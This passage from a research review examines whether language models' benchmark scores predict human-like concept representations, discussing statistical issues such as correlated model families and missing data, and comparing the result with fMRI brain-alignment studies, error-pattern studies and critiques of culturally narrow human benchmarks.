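Models from the same family share training text, design and sometimes most of their parameters, so a significance test that treats them as independent overstates the evidence for a correlation. Listing every model four times would be an extreme version of this problem. The correlation wouldn't change, but the test would treat it as four times as much evidence. Hardy and colleagues call the problem pseudo-replication and point out that many leaderboard entries are modified versions of a few base models, which makes results look more precise than they are.

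The statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would provide as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where *ρ* is the average correlation between cases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied it to nine language models that judged the same items. Their errors correlated at 0.391 on average, so the nine models were worth only 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although independent judges would have been expected to do that less than once.

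For models grouped in families, *n* − 1 is the number of other models in each model's family. For a correlation between two measures, *ρ* is roughly the product of the family resemblances in the two measures. Resemblance is 1 if all members of a family have the same score, and 0 if they are no more alike than unrelated models. Sorting the 75 ranked models into 14 families gives a resemblance of about 0.24 for alignment, which is fairly low because most families include both base and tuned models, or both very small and large ones.

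The resemblance in BBH scores isn't known, but it can't be more than 1. In that worst case, 40 models in families of five would count as 40/(1 + 4 × 0.24), or about 20 independent models. The 95% interval for BBH's correlation would widen from 0.56–0.85 to 0.44–0.89, so the link would still be clear. The interval for MuSR would run from −0.10 to 0.69, so its correlation of 0.36 could easily be chance.

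Families are only a rough guide to which models are alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 349 models on Hugging Face and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and a further 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that, among 30 models, a measure of lineage did not improve predictions of shared errors after controlling for a measure of how similarly the models generate answers. Two models from different companies can therefore be near-duplicates in practice, and grouping by family would miss this.

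Studdiford and colleagues drew 10,000 random subsets of 50 models, but used them only to test design features. Applying the same method to the benchmark correlations wouldn't solve the problem. It draws models one at a time, so most subsets contain several members of each large family. Two subsets also share about 32 models on average, so their results are more alike than those of two new samples would be. Even if the models were unrelated, the spread across subsets would understate the uncertainty by about a quarter.

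A better method would draw whole model families at random, or leave out one family at a time. If the correlation with BBH stayed near 0.74 without Qwen, and again without Gemma, it would be unlikely to depend on one developer's practices.

### Models without scores

The correlations also leave out every model without a public benchmark score, and these models probably aren't a random selection. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), which also uses leaderboard data, assumes that among models with the same abilities, whether a score is missing is unrelated to a model's answers. It adds that scores can be missing in blocks when researchers combine two versions of the leaderboard that used different benchmarks.

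The models missing benchmark scores in the 77-model study are probably the newest ones. The leaderboard closed early in 2025, and 18 of the 75 ranked models date from that year, including all the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. The three larger base Gemma 3 models have low alignment scores, so including them would lower the correlation if they did well on BBH. The tuned versions are among the best aligned and would probably raise it. Excluding the 2025 models lowers the correlation between tuning and alignment from 0.61 to 0.58, so the worst-case figure for BBH hardly changes. All these models are free to download, so running the missing benchmarks would be better than estimating their effect.

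### An experiment that would show causation

None of these adjustments can show that improving what BBH measures would give a model more human-like concepts. Showing this would require training models that differ in only one feature. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) provides a template for base training. It includes models that differ only in how their developers filtered the training text, for example whether they kept all of it or only the longest quarter of the examples.

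*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) fine-tuned many base models on many data sets. A data set's similarity to a test hardly predicted how much training on it improved the test score (r = 0.11). Researchers would therefore need to measure whether a data set improves a particular ability, and can't assume it does because the data looks relevant.

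An experiment to test this could train five versions of one base model on equal amounts of text. The first would get more ordinary text, the second would practise choosing between two given options, the third would get text rich in facts about everyday objects, and the fourth would get a mixture of the second and third. The fifth would practise BBH's logic and ordering puzzles. The practice questions would have to exclude the 128 objects and any judgments of similarity. Repeating the experiment with base models from several families, and with different random starting points, would show whether the results were specific to one model.

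The researchers would then test each version on BBH, IFEval and the triplet test, and examine its hidden states. Linhardt and colleagues found that hidden states can be human-like even in small models that answer badly. If practice with the format raised alignment in the answers but left the hidden states unchanged, the triplet test would be measuring how well a model follows instructions. If the facts raised both BBH scores and alignment, broad knowledge would be a common cause of the two. And if the puzzles raised BBH scores by ten points without changing alignment, a developer could improve a model's leaderboard rank without making its concepts more human-like.

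## Do other concepts and brain recordings give the same answer?

Language models with higher benchmark scores also tend to match people's brain activity better. The brain results differ most on instruction tuning, which strongly affects alignment measured from written answers but has little or no detectable effect on the match with brain activity. Nobody seems to have published the benchmark correlations for other kinds of concept. Studdiford and colleagues repeated their analysis of design features with 213 emotion words and got similar results, but they didn't report how benchmark scores relate to alignment on those words.

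### The repeat with emotion words

The emotion words, which include "dread", "love", "alienation" and "rage", come from a 1987 study by the psychologist Phillip Shaver and colleagues. Studdiford and colleagues followed the same procedure as for the 128 objects. The first three rows of the table are simple correlations with alignment, and the last two are coefficients from the regression on all the design features.

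| Design feature | 128 objects | 213 emotion words |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each hidden state (*r*) | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| MLP width (*r*) | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Context length (*r*) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Instruction tuning (coefficient) | 0.135 | 0.235 |
| Number of attention heads (coefficient) | −0.048 | −0.178 |

The correlations are nearly the same for both sets of words. Tuning seems to matter more for emotion words, but the standard error of that estimate is about twice as large (0.046 versus 0.024), so the difference could be due to chance.

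Emotions like alienation can't be photographed, so people presumably judged the emotion words as words, just as the models did. The same design features still predicted alignment, so their importance in the main result doesn't come from the mismatch between photographs and names. The emotion words also have no division as easy as the one between animals and vehicles, although a model can still score somewhat higher by separating pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones.

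The maps of the emotion words may be less accurate than those of the objects. With 213 words and 30 dimensions, the formula *d n* log *n* gives about 49,400 answers, compared with 26,880 for the objects. If each model again gave 35,000 answers, each word appeared in about 490 questions, compared with 820 for each object.

The study's table of benchmark correlations covers only everyday objects, so the evidence linking benchmark scores to human-like concepts comes only from those objects so far. Studdiford and colleagues already have an emotion-word alignment score for each model, so they could calculate the correlations for emotion words without running any model again.

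### Which objects do models place best?

Alignment also varies among the 128 objects. Studdiford and colleagues measured the distance between each object's position on a model's map and its position on the human map, then tried to predict this distance from nine properties of the object, such as how familiar or memorable it is. Models placed objects closer to their human positions when people rated the objects as more concrete or more typical of their category, and farther away when the word for the object had several meanings.

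The result for ambiguous words may come partly from the photographs, which showed people which kind of bow or mouse was meant. The study's list of concepts confuses two meanings of "honeypot", which it files under containers but defines as a South African shrub. A model that took the word to mean the shrub would lose points for a reasonable answer.

Studdiford and colleagues also compared whole categories. Alignment was higher within furniture and containers than within animals and food, and the order of the categories was fairly consistent across models. They describe this as a difference between inanimate and animate things, although foods such as waffles are inanimate. Category size could also explain the difference. There are seven containers and ten pieces of furniture, but 20 animals and 31 foods, and a Procrustes fit has more freedom when it has fewer points to match. If both maps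 were spread equally across 30 dimensions and each category were fitted separately, two unrelated maps would reach an R² of about 0.9 for the seven containers, but less than 0.6 for the 31 foods. Real maps are less evenly spread, so their chance levels would be lower, but small categories would still have an advantage. Shuffling the names within each category would show how much of the difference remains after accounting for category size.

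Concreteness matters more when a set includes both concrete and abstract words. For *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, 40 German speakers judged all 9,880 possible triplets of 40 nouns. The researchers then removed concreteness from the embeddings of five older models by fitting a formula that predicts a word's embedding from its concreteness rating and subtracting the prediction. The correlation with human similarities fell by 20.6% on average, and by 26% for word2vec. Removing word frequency, word length or similarity of spelling never lowered it by more than 7.6%.

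Removing concreteness left about four fifths of the correlation between people and models, so something else must account for most of the match. The paper nevertheless concludes that concreteness critically drives the match. The choice of words also favoured finding an effect of concreteness, because the researchers sorted nouns into 19 clusters, took the cluster in which concreteness varied most, and picked very concrete and very abstract words from it.

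In the 77-model study, models can't score well just by separating concrete words from abstract ones, because the objects are all concrete and the emotion words are all abstract. A mixed set would probably raise the scores of weak and strong models alike, because even fastText separates the two kinds of word to some extent. That could weaken the correlation with benchmarks, since a distinction every model gets right does little to distinguish better models from worse ones.

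### What a brain recording measures

Most of the brain studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow that follow brain activity. The scanner records a number every second or two for each voxel, a block of the brain a few millimetres across. A person reads, listens or looks at pictures in the scanner, and researchers run the same text, or captions of the same pictures, through a language model and record its hidden states. They test whether the hidden states and the brain measurements follow the same pattern. This differs from a comparison with similarity judgments because brain activity during reading reflects grammar, attention, eye movements and how surprising the next word is, as well as the meaning of the words. But it doesn't require the model to answer questions.

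### Knowledge, size and the brain in 2023

*Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) compared three sets of fMRI recordings with 25 T5 and LLaMA models, which ranged from 77 million to 33 billion parameters. For one set, eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, one word every half second.

Aw and colleagues used a fitted mapping. For each voxel, a computer looks for the weights that best turn a model's hidden state into the voxel's activity:

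$$\hat{y}_s = b + w_1 h_{s1} + w_2 h_{s2} + \dots + w_k h_{sk}$$

Here *h<sub>s1</sub>* to *h<sub>sk</sub>* are the numbers in the hidden state for a piece of text *s*, and *ŷ<sub>s</sub>* is the predicted activity. The computer finds the weights using one part of the text, then predicts activity for the rest. Brain alignment is the correlation between the predicted and measured activity at the model's best layer.

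Brain alignment correlated with the logarithm of model size (0.95) and with MMLU scores (0.81). Its correlation with BBH scores was much weaker, but varied greatly between types of task.

| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Models' average accuracy | Correlation with brain alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 | 36% | 0.81 |
| BBH, all tasks | 23 | 28% | 0.38 |
| BBH, world knowledge | 5 | 36% | 0.68 |
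| BBH, algorithmic | 8 | 22% | 0.19 |
| BBH, language understanding | 3 | 43% | 0.16 |
| BBH, multilingual | 1 | 19% | −0.04 |
| BBH, other | 6 | 27% | 0.48 |

BBH is the best predictor of alignment in the 77-model study, but here its overall correlation isn't statistically significant. These older models did badly on BBH, which may have weakened the correlation, as probably happened with MuSR in the 77-model study. The breakdown by task is still useful because the 77-model study doesn't have one. Scores on the world-knowledge tasks predicted brain alignment but scores on the logic puzzles did not, which fits Studdiford and colleagues' view that alignment depends on broad knowledge. However, this contrast is less clear than it looks because the models were also less accurate on the puzzles.

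The significance levels in this table fit a sample of 17 models, not 25. The study included 17 instruction-tuned models, so Aw and colleagues probably left the base models out of these correlations. If so, differences between tuned and base models can't explain the link with MMLU, but model size easily could. Size explains about 90% of the variation in brain alignment, and larger models usually know more.

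Instruction tuning raised brain alignment by 6.2% on average. To find out why, Aw and colleagues trained one copy of LLaMA-7B on a set of instructions and answers, and another on the same material without the instructions. Brain alignment rose in both copies, but it rose more in the one trained with the instructions. Tuning did not make the models better at predicting how long people take to read each word, and that ability was not strongly related to model size or benchmark scores either.

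### A wider range of benchmarks in 2024

In *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024) used RSA instead of a fitted mapping to compare 16 models with fMRI recordings of five people reading sentences. Similarity to the brain rose with scores on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which a model chooses how a sentence continues. It also rose with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' replies. The paper plots these relationships without giving coefficients, so we can't say how they compare with the earlier 0.81 for MMLU. All 16 models also descend from just three: LLaMA, Llama 2 and Mistral-7B.

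Llama-2-70B-chat was an exception. It was far ahead of the other models in Chatbot Arena but only slightly ahead in similarity to the brain (0.266, against 0.259 for the 13-billion-parameter version). A large gain in people's preference for a model's replies can therefore come with only a small gain in its similarity to human brain activity.

Ren and colleagues found a clearer benefit from tuning than Aw and colleagues did. The chat versions of Llama 2 were 8% to 15% more similar to the brain than the base versions. But the quality of the training examples mattered. A version of Mistral-7B tuned on a large set of conversations was slightly less similar to the brain than its base model, while a version tuned on a much smaller and cleaner selection was slightly more similar.

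### The same six benchmarks against brain activity

*Alignment between Brains and AI* is the closest parallel to the 77-model study. It covers all six benchmarks and 36 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Four people were scanned while they looked at thousands of photographs. The researchers gave the models a caption of each photograph and used CKA to compare the models' hidden states with the people's brain activity.

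| Benchmark | Correlation with alignment on objects, 77-model study | Correlation with brain alignment, 36 models | 95% interval for brain alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.70 to 0.91 |
| MMLU (MMLU-Pro in the brain study) | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| IFEval | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.59 to 0.88 |
| MATH | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.58 to 0.87 |
| GPQA | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.57 to 0.87 |
| MuSR | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.42 to 0.81 |

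The benchmarks come in the same order in both studies, apart from a tie between MATH and GPQA. The average of the six scores had a correlation of 0.89, higher than any single score. Chatbot Arena had a correlation of 0.73, apparently based on only about 26 models.

Anyone who tests many benchmarks will find some correlations by luck, so the researchers corrected their significance levels for the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The correction made almost no difference because the correlations are so strong. The weakest, for MuSR, still has a p-value of about 0.00001.

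This correction accounts for chance results from running many tests, but not for the other problems. The 36 models include related models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and model size could again be a common cause. Size could also affect the similarity measure itself, because the bias that Murphy and colleagues found in uncorrected CKA favours wider models, which also tend to have higher benchmark scores.

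The matching order also doesn't prove that the same thing explains both sets of correlations, because any measure that rises with general ability would tend to put the benchmarks in a similar order. But bad answers can't explain the brain results, so they probably aren't the only reason that weak models look less human in the 77-model study.

The same study followed models from the Pythia family through training. Their match with brain activity levelled off after about 10% of the training text, when their scores on two language tests were only about half their final level. The researchers suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards better performance. The timing fits this explanation, but it would also fit if models simply learned easy regularities in language first, and those happened to be the ones that brain recordings pick up. The plateau matters more for someone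 choosing a model, because benchmark scores can keep rising long after the match with the brain stops improving.

### Size without tuning

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion about tuning in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, published in *Nature Computational Science*. They scanned the brains and tracked the eye movements of 50 native English speakers reading five science articles. Larger models matched both brain activity and eye movements better, with no sign of levelling off between 774 million and 65 billion parameters. Tuned models did no better than base models of the same size. The researchers repeated the comparison with recordings of people listening to a Chinese audiobook and got the same result.

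The most likely reason the studies disagree is that they used different data from the models. Aw and colleagues and Ren and colleagues used hidden states, while Gao and colleagues used attention weights, which record how much the model draws on each earlier word when it processes a new one. These weights suit a comparison with eye movements, because readers also look back at earlier words. But tuning hardly changed most of these models' attention weights on plain text, so it would hardly change how well those weights matched the brain.

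The method may also have favoured larger models. The fitted mapping uses one predictor for each attention head, and the number of heads rises from 12 in the smallest GPT-2 to 64 in the largest LLaMA. Gao and colleagues limited overfitting by penalising large weights and testing on sentences they hadn't used for the fit, but having more predictors could still improve the mapping's predictions.

Other evidence favours a small benefit from tuning. A 2025 study by Lei and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of 14 models with fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, and the tuned versions consistently matched the recordings better. But the gains are modest compared with those in the 77-model study, where tuned models have nearly twice the average alignment of base models. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the scales differ and the brain studies mostly used older models.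 But the difference in gains is large enough to suggest that much of the benefit of tuning in the 77-model study comes from better answers rather than more human-like concepts.

### Accurate models with unusual errors

A benchmark score also doesn't show which questions a model gets wrong. Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, examined this with abstract patterns. Twenty-five people saw rows of icons that followed a rule, such as ABCDDCBA, and chose the missing last icon from four options. Eight language models did the same task with words in place of icons. Each person and model had a separate accuracy for each of the eight patterns.

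| Model | Overall accuracy | Correlation with people's accuracy across the eight patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.75% | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.50% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 75.00% | 0.75 |
| Phi-4 | 32.00% | 0.78 |

People averaged 82.66% accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B came closest to that, but Phi-4, which did little better than guessing, had a much more human-like pattern of difficulty. *Moderate evidence for large language models reflecting human neurocognition during abstract reasoning* (Pinier, Stevenson and Nunez, 2025), an earlier report on the same experiment, gave an even lower correlation between Llama's pattern and people's, 0.27.

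However, eight patterns are very few for estimating a correlation. The 95% interval for Llama's 0.42 runs from about −0.40 to 0.87, and the interval for Phi-4's 0.78 runs from 0.17 to 0.96, so the two models may not differ. The experiment makes it plausible that an accurate model can have difficulty with different things than people do, but it can't establish how often this happens.

The researchers also used scalp electrodes to record participants' brain activity each time their gaze settled on an icon. Patterns that the models represented similarly tended to produce similar activity at the front of the head, with an average correlation of 0.61. All eight models matched the brain recordings to some degree, but the most accurate models were not consistently the closest match. Eight models are too few to reveal any but a very strong relationship, so this result doesn't contradict the 36-model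 study. The task is also very different from comparing concepts like lion and taxi, because the rule is the same whatever the icons depict.

### Why brains and judgments can disagree

The brain studies mostly use connected text, while the triplet test uses single words. In a sentence such as "The taxi driver swerved to avoid an owl", a model's hidden states reflect the grammar and the events as well as the objects. A model can process such sentences well and still place owls too close to taxis when given the words alone. Pinier and colleagues also point out that features of connected text unrelated to concepts, such as sentence length or word frequency, can inflate a model's match with the brain.

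Models can also score well more easily with a fitted mapping than with a fixed comparison. In the earlier example with four objects, the model that weights category and colour equally has a Procrustes R² of only 0.80. A fitted mapping could triple the weight on category and reproduce the human positions exactly. It tests whether the model contains the information that people use, whereas a fixed comparison also tests whether the model gives that information the same importance as people do. A base model could therefore do well with a fitted mapping but badly in a fixed comparison.

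This difference can't explain everything, because Ren and colleagues used a fixed comparison and still found that tuning helped. Aw and colleagues report similar trends with RSA and CKA. To test this directly, researchers could show people the 128 object names in a scanner, ask the same people for triplet judgments, and compare each model's hidden states with both the brain recordings and the judgments.

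### Whose concepts are the standard?

All these comparisons treat particular groups of people as the human standard. *Stop Using Culturally Biased Human Cognitive Benchmarks to Evaluate LLMs*, a 2026 position paper, objects that these groups are narrow and typically Western, although culture affects how people think as well as what they think about. The paper argues that because models learn from text from all over the world, there is no reason to expect them to think like any one population. The THINGS map is based on 12,340 people, but even that many online workers can still be a narrow sample. Several of the 128 objects, such as bok choy, kimono, baklava and kilt, are common in some places and exotic in others. Someone who cooks bok choy every week may put it next to leek, while someone who has only seen it in restaurants may put it with other foreign dishes.

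Defenders of the method can reply that the basic arrangement of concepts varies little between cultures. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025), by some of the researchers behind the 77-model study, states that human conceptual structures are consistent across cultures, while those of language models change with the task. It cites *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, but that study's triplet test covered only 30 items and 18 people, who made 200 judgments each, which is weak support for a claim about people in general. Defenders who make this reply also concede the position paper's other objection, that a model's answers shift with small changes in the prompt and so may not reveal a stable structure.

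A better reply is that the benchmark correlations don't need a universal standard, because they depend on how models rank against one group of people. A bias in that group matters only if it favours some models over others, which it could do by, for example, penalising models that learned from more Chinese text. But the best-aligned model in the 77-model study is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, so any such penalty can't be very large. In the study by Hong and colleagues, newer models also matched Mandarin speakers' word ratings better than GPT-3.5 did. The benefit of model size that Gao and colleagues found held for Chinese listeners too.

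This supports the ranking, but not calling the embeddings "human-like". An alignment of 0.49 with the THINGS map measures resemblance to the people who made those judgments, and a model could score lower because it resembles other people instead. Collecting triplet judgments of the same objects in Lagos, Chengdu and Lima would show how much the human maps differ and whether BBH scores predict alignment equally well with each.
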